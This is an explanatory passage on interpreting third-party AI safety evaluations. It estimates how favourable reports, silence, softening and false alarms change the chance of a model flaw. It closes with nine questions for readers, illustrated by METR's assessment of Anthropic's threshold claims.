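Readers should worry more about silence from the commissioned evaluator than about anything it publishes except a report of a flaw. Silence raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 33%, because in 30 of the 120 cases of silence the evaluator found a flaw that the public never heard about. Silence from the other two evaluators means the same as a favourable report, because they would have reported any flaw they found.

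### How the assumptions change the result

More access would make the commissioned evaluator's favourable reports much more reassuring. If it found 80% of flaws under the same publication terms, the chance of a flaw after a favourable report would be 9%. If it found only 30%, as the outsider does, the chance would be 16%. Its favourable reports are more reassuring than the outsider's if it finds at least 39% of flaws.

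Softening can undo this advantage. If half of the flaws found ended up in favourable reports, instead of a fifth, the 13% would rise to 16%. Under the old rules, Gujarat's pollution auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when 59% were, so they reported roughly 88% of violations as compliant. With *r* at 0.88, a favourable report would leave the chance of a flaw at about 20%, where it started. There is no evidence that AI evaluators soften findings this often, but readers usually can't rule it out from the report alone.

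The starting estimate affects every result:

| Chance of a flaw before testing | After a favourable commissioned report | After a favourable outsider's report | After a favourable deep-access report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 13% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 41% | 17% |

A reader who began with serious doubts about a model should still have some after reading even the best of these reports. Two people can accept the same evaluation and reasonably disagree about the model because they started with different estimates of how safe it was.

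Silence is much more informative when evaluators regularly publish dull results. If they stay silent in only 1% of the cases where they find nothing, silence from the commissioned evaluator raises the chance of a flaw to 79%. If they stay silent in half of those cases, the chance is 17%, slightly lower than before the test. Readers also have to know that a test took place, so an evaluator that leaves silently deprives them of evidence.

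A second evaluation can be useful even if neither evaluation is very good. If the commissioned evaluator and the outsider both publish favourable reports, and they miss flaws independently of each other, the chance of a flaw falls to about 10%. Evaluators who use the same test questions or company records will tend to miss the same flaws, so the second report would add less.

False alarms would mostly make unfavourable reports less reliable. If the evaluator with deep access wrongly reported a flaw in 10% of sound models, it would make 80 false reports along with its 160 true ones, so a third of its unfavourable reports would be wrong. Its favourable reports would be almost as reassuring as before.

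### Questions to ask about an evaluation

Readers rarely have numbers for these formulas, but they can ask what would make each number high or low. The two cases show why the answers matter.

1. Is the evaluation about the claim that the developer is making? METR's figure of two covered all causes of faster progress, while Anthropic's claim concerned only AI. A news report that used one to refute the other would be comparing different things. The reader should write down the model, the date and the exact risk in the claim, then look for the same three in the evaluation.

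2. If the claim were false, would this work probably have shown it? The time available, the level of access and the evaluator's skill all affect the answer. It also matters whether the evaluator could run the model and choose which records to read. METR had generous access to Anthropic's data but couldn't repeat the tests behind the scores. If the evaluator doesn't say what it could have missed, the reader should assume that it could have missed a lot.

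3. If the evaluator had found something serious, would the public know? The reader should find out whether the developer could stop the report or change its conclusions, and look for an example of the evaluator publishing something unwelcome. METR's statement that the August report understated the acceleration is such an example.

4. Did anyone outside the company know that the evaluation was under way? If so, a missing report is evidence. If the public hears only about evaluations that the developer chooses to cite, the favourable ones could be a small part of the total.

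5. Does the evaluator's conclusion go further than the evidence readers can see? METR's public benchmark analysis supports an acceleration of uncertain size. Its more confident judgement about the size and cause depends partly on redacted evidence, so accepting it means trusting METR. That can be reasonable, but the reader should notice when it happens.

6. Could the evaluator afford to disagree? Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic. He cites METR's small staff, its social ties to employees of AI companies and the fact that Anthropic can withdraw its access. He also points out that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees, and that an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside from an audit. METR's November criticism shows that it can contradict Anthropic in public. It doesn't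 answer his point about authority, because METR still can't compel Anthropic to disclose anything or change its behaviour.

7. Is there an account based on different evidence? Hugging Face had its own records of the July attack, and Epoch AI used public data to study the speed of AI progress. Even a less detailed account can be valuable if the developer doesn't control its sources. Two reports based on the developer's logs are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

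8. Is the conclusion still current? Less than three months passed between Anthropic's statement in August that it had not reached a doubling and its statement to investors that it had met the threshold. A safety claim about a fast-moving company should carry a date, and readers should look for newer models, incidents and corrections before relying on it.

9. What has the developer promised to do if the claim stops being true? A threshold matters much less if nothing happens when a company crosses it. Anthropic tied its threshold to better protection against theft and to closer monitoring of its AI development. Now that it says it has met the threshold, readers should ask for evidence that it has taken those steps.
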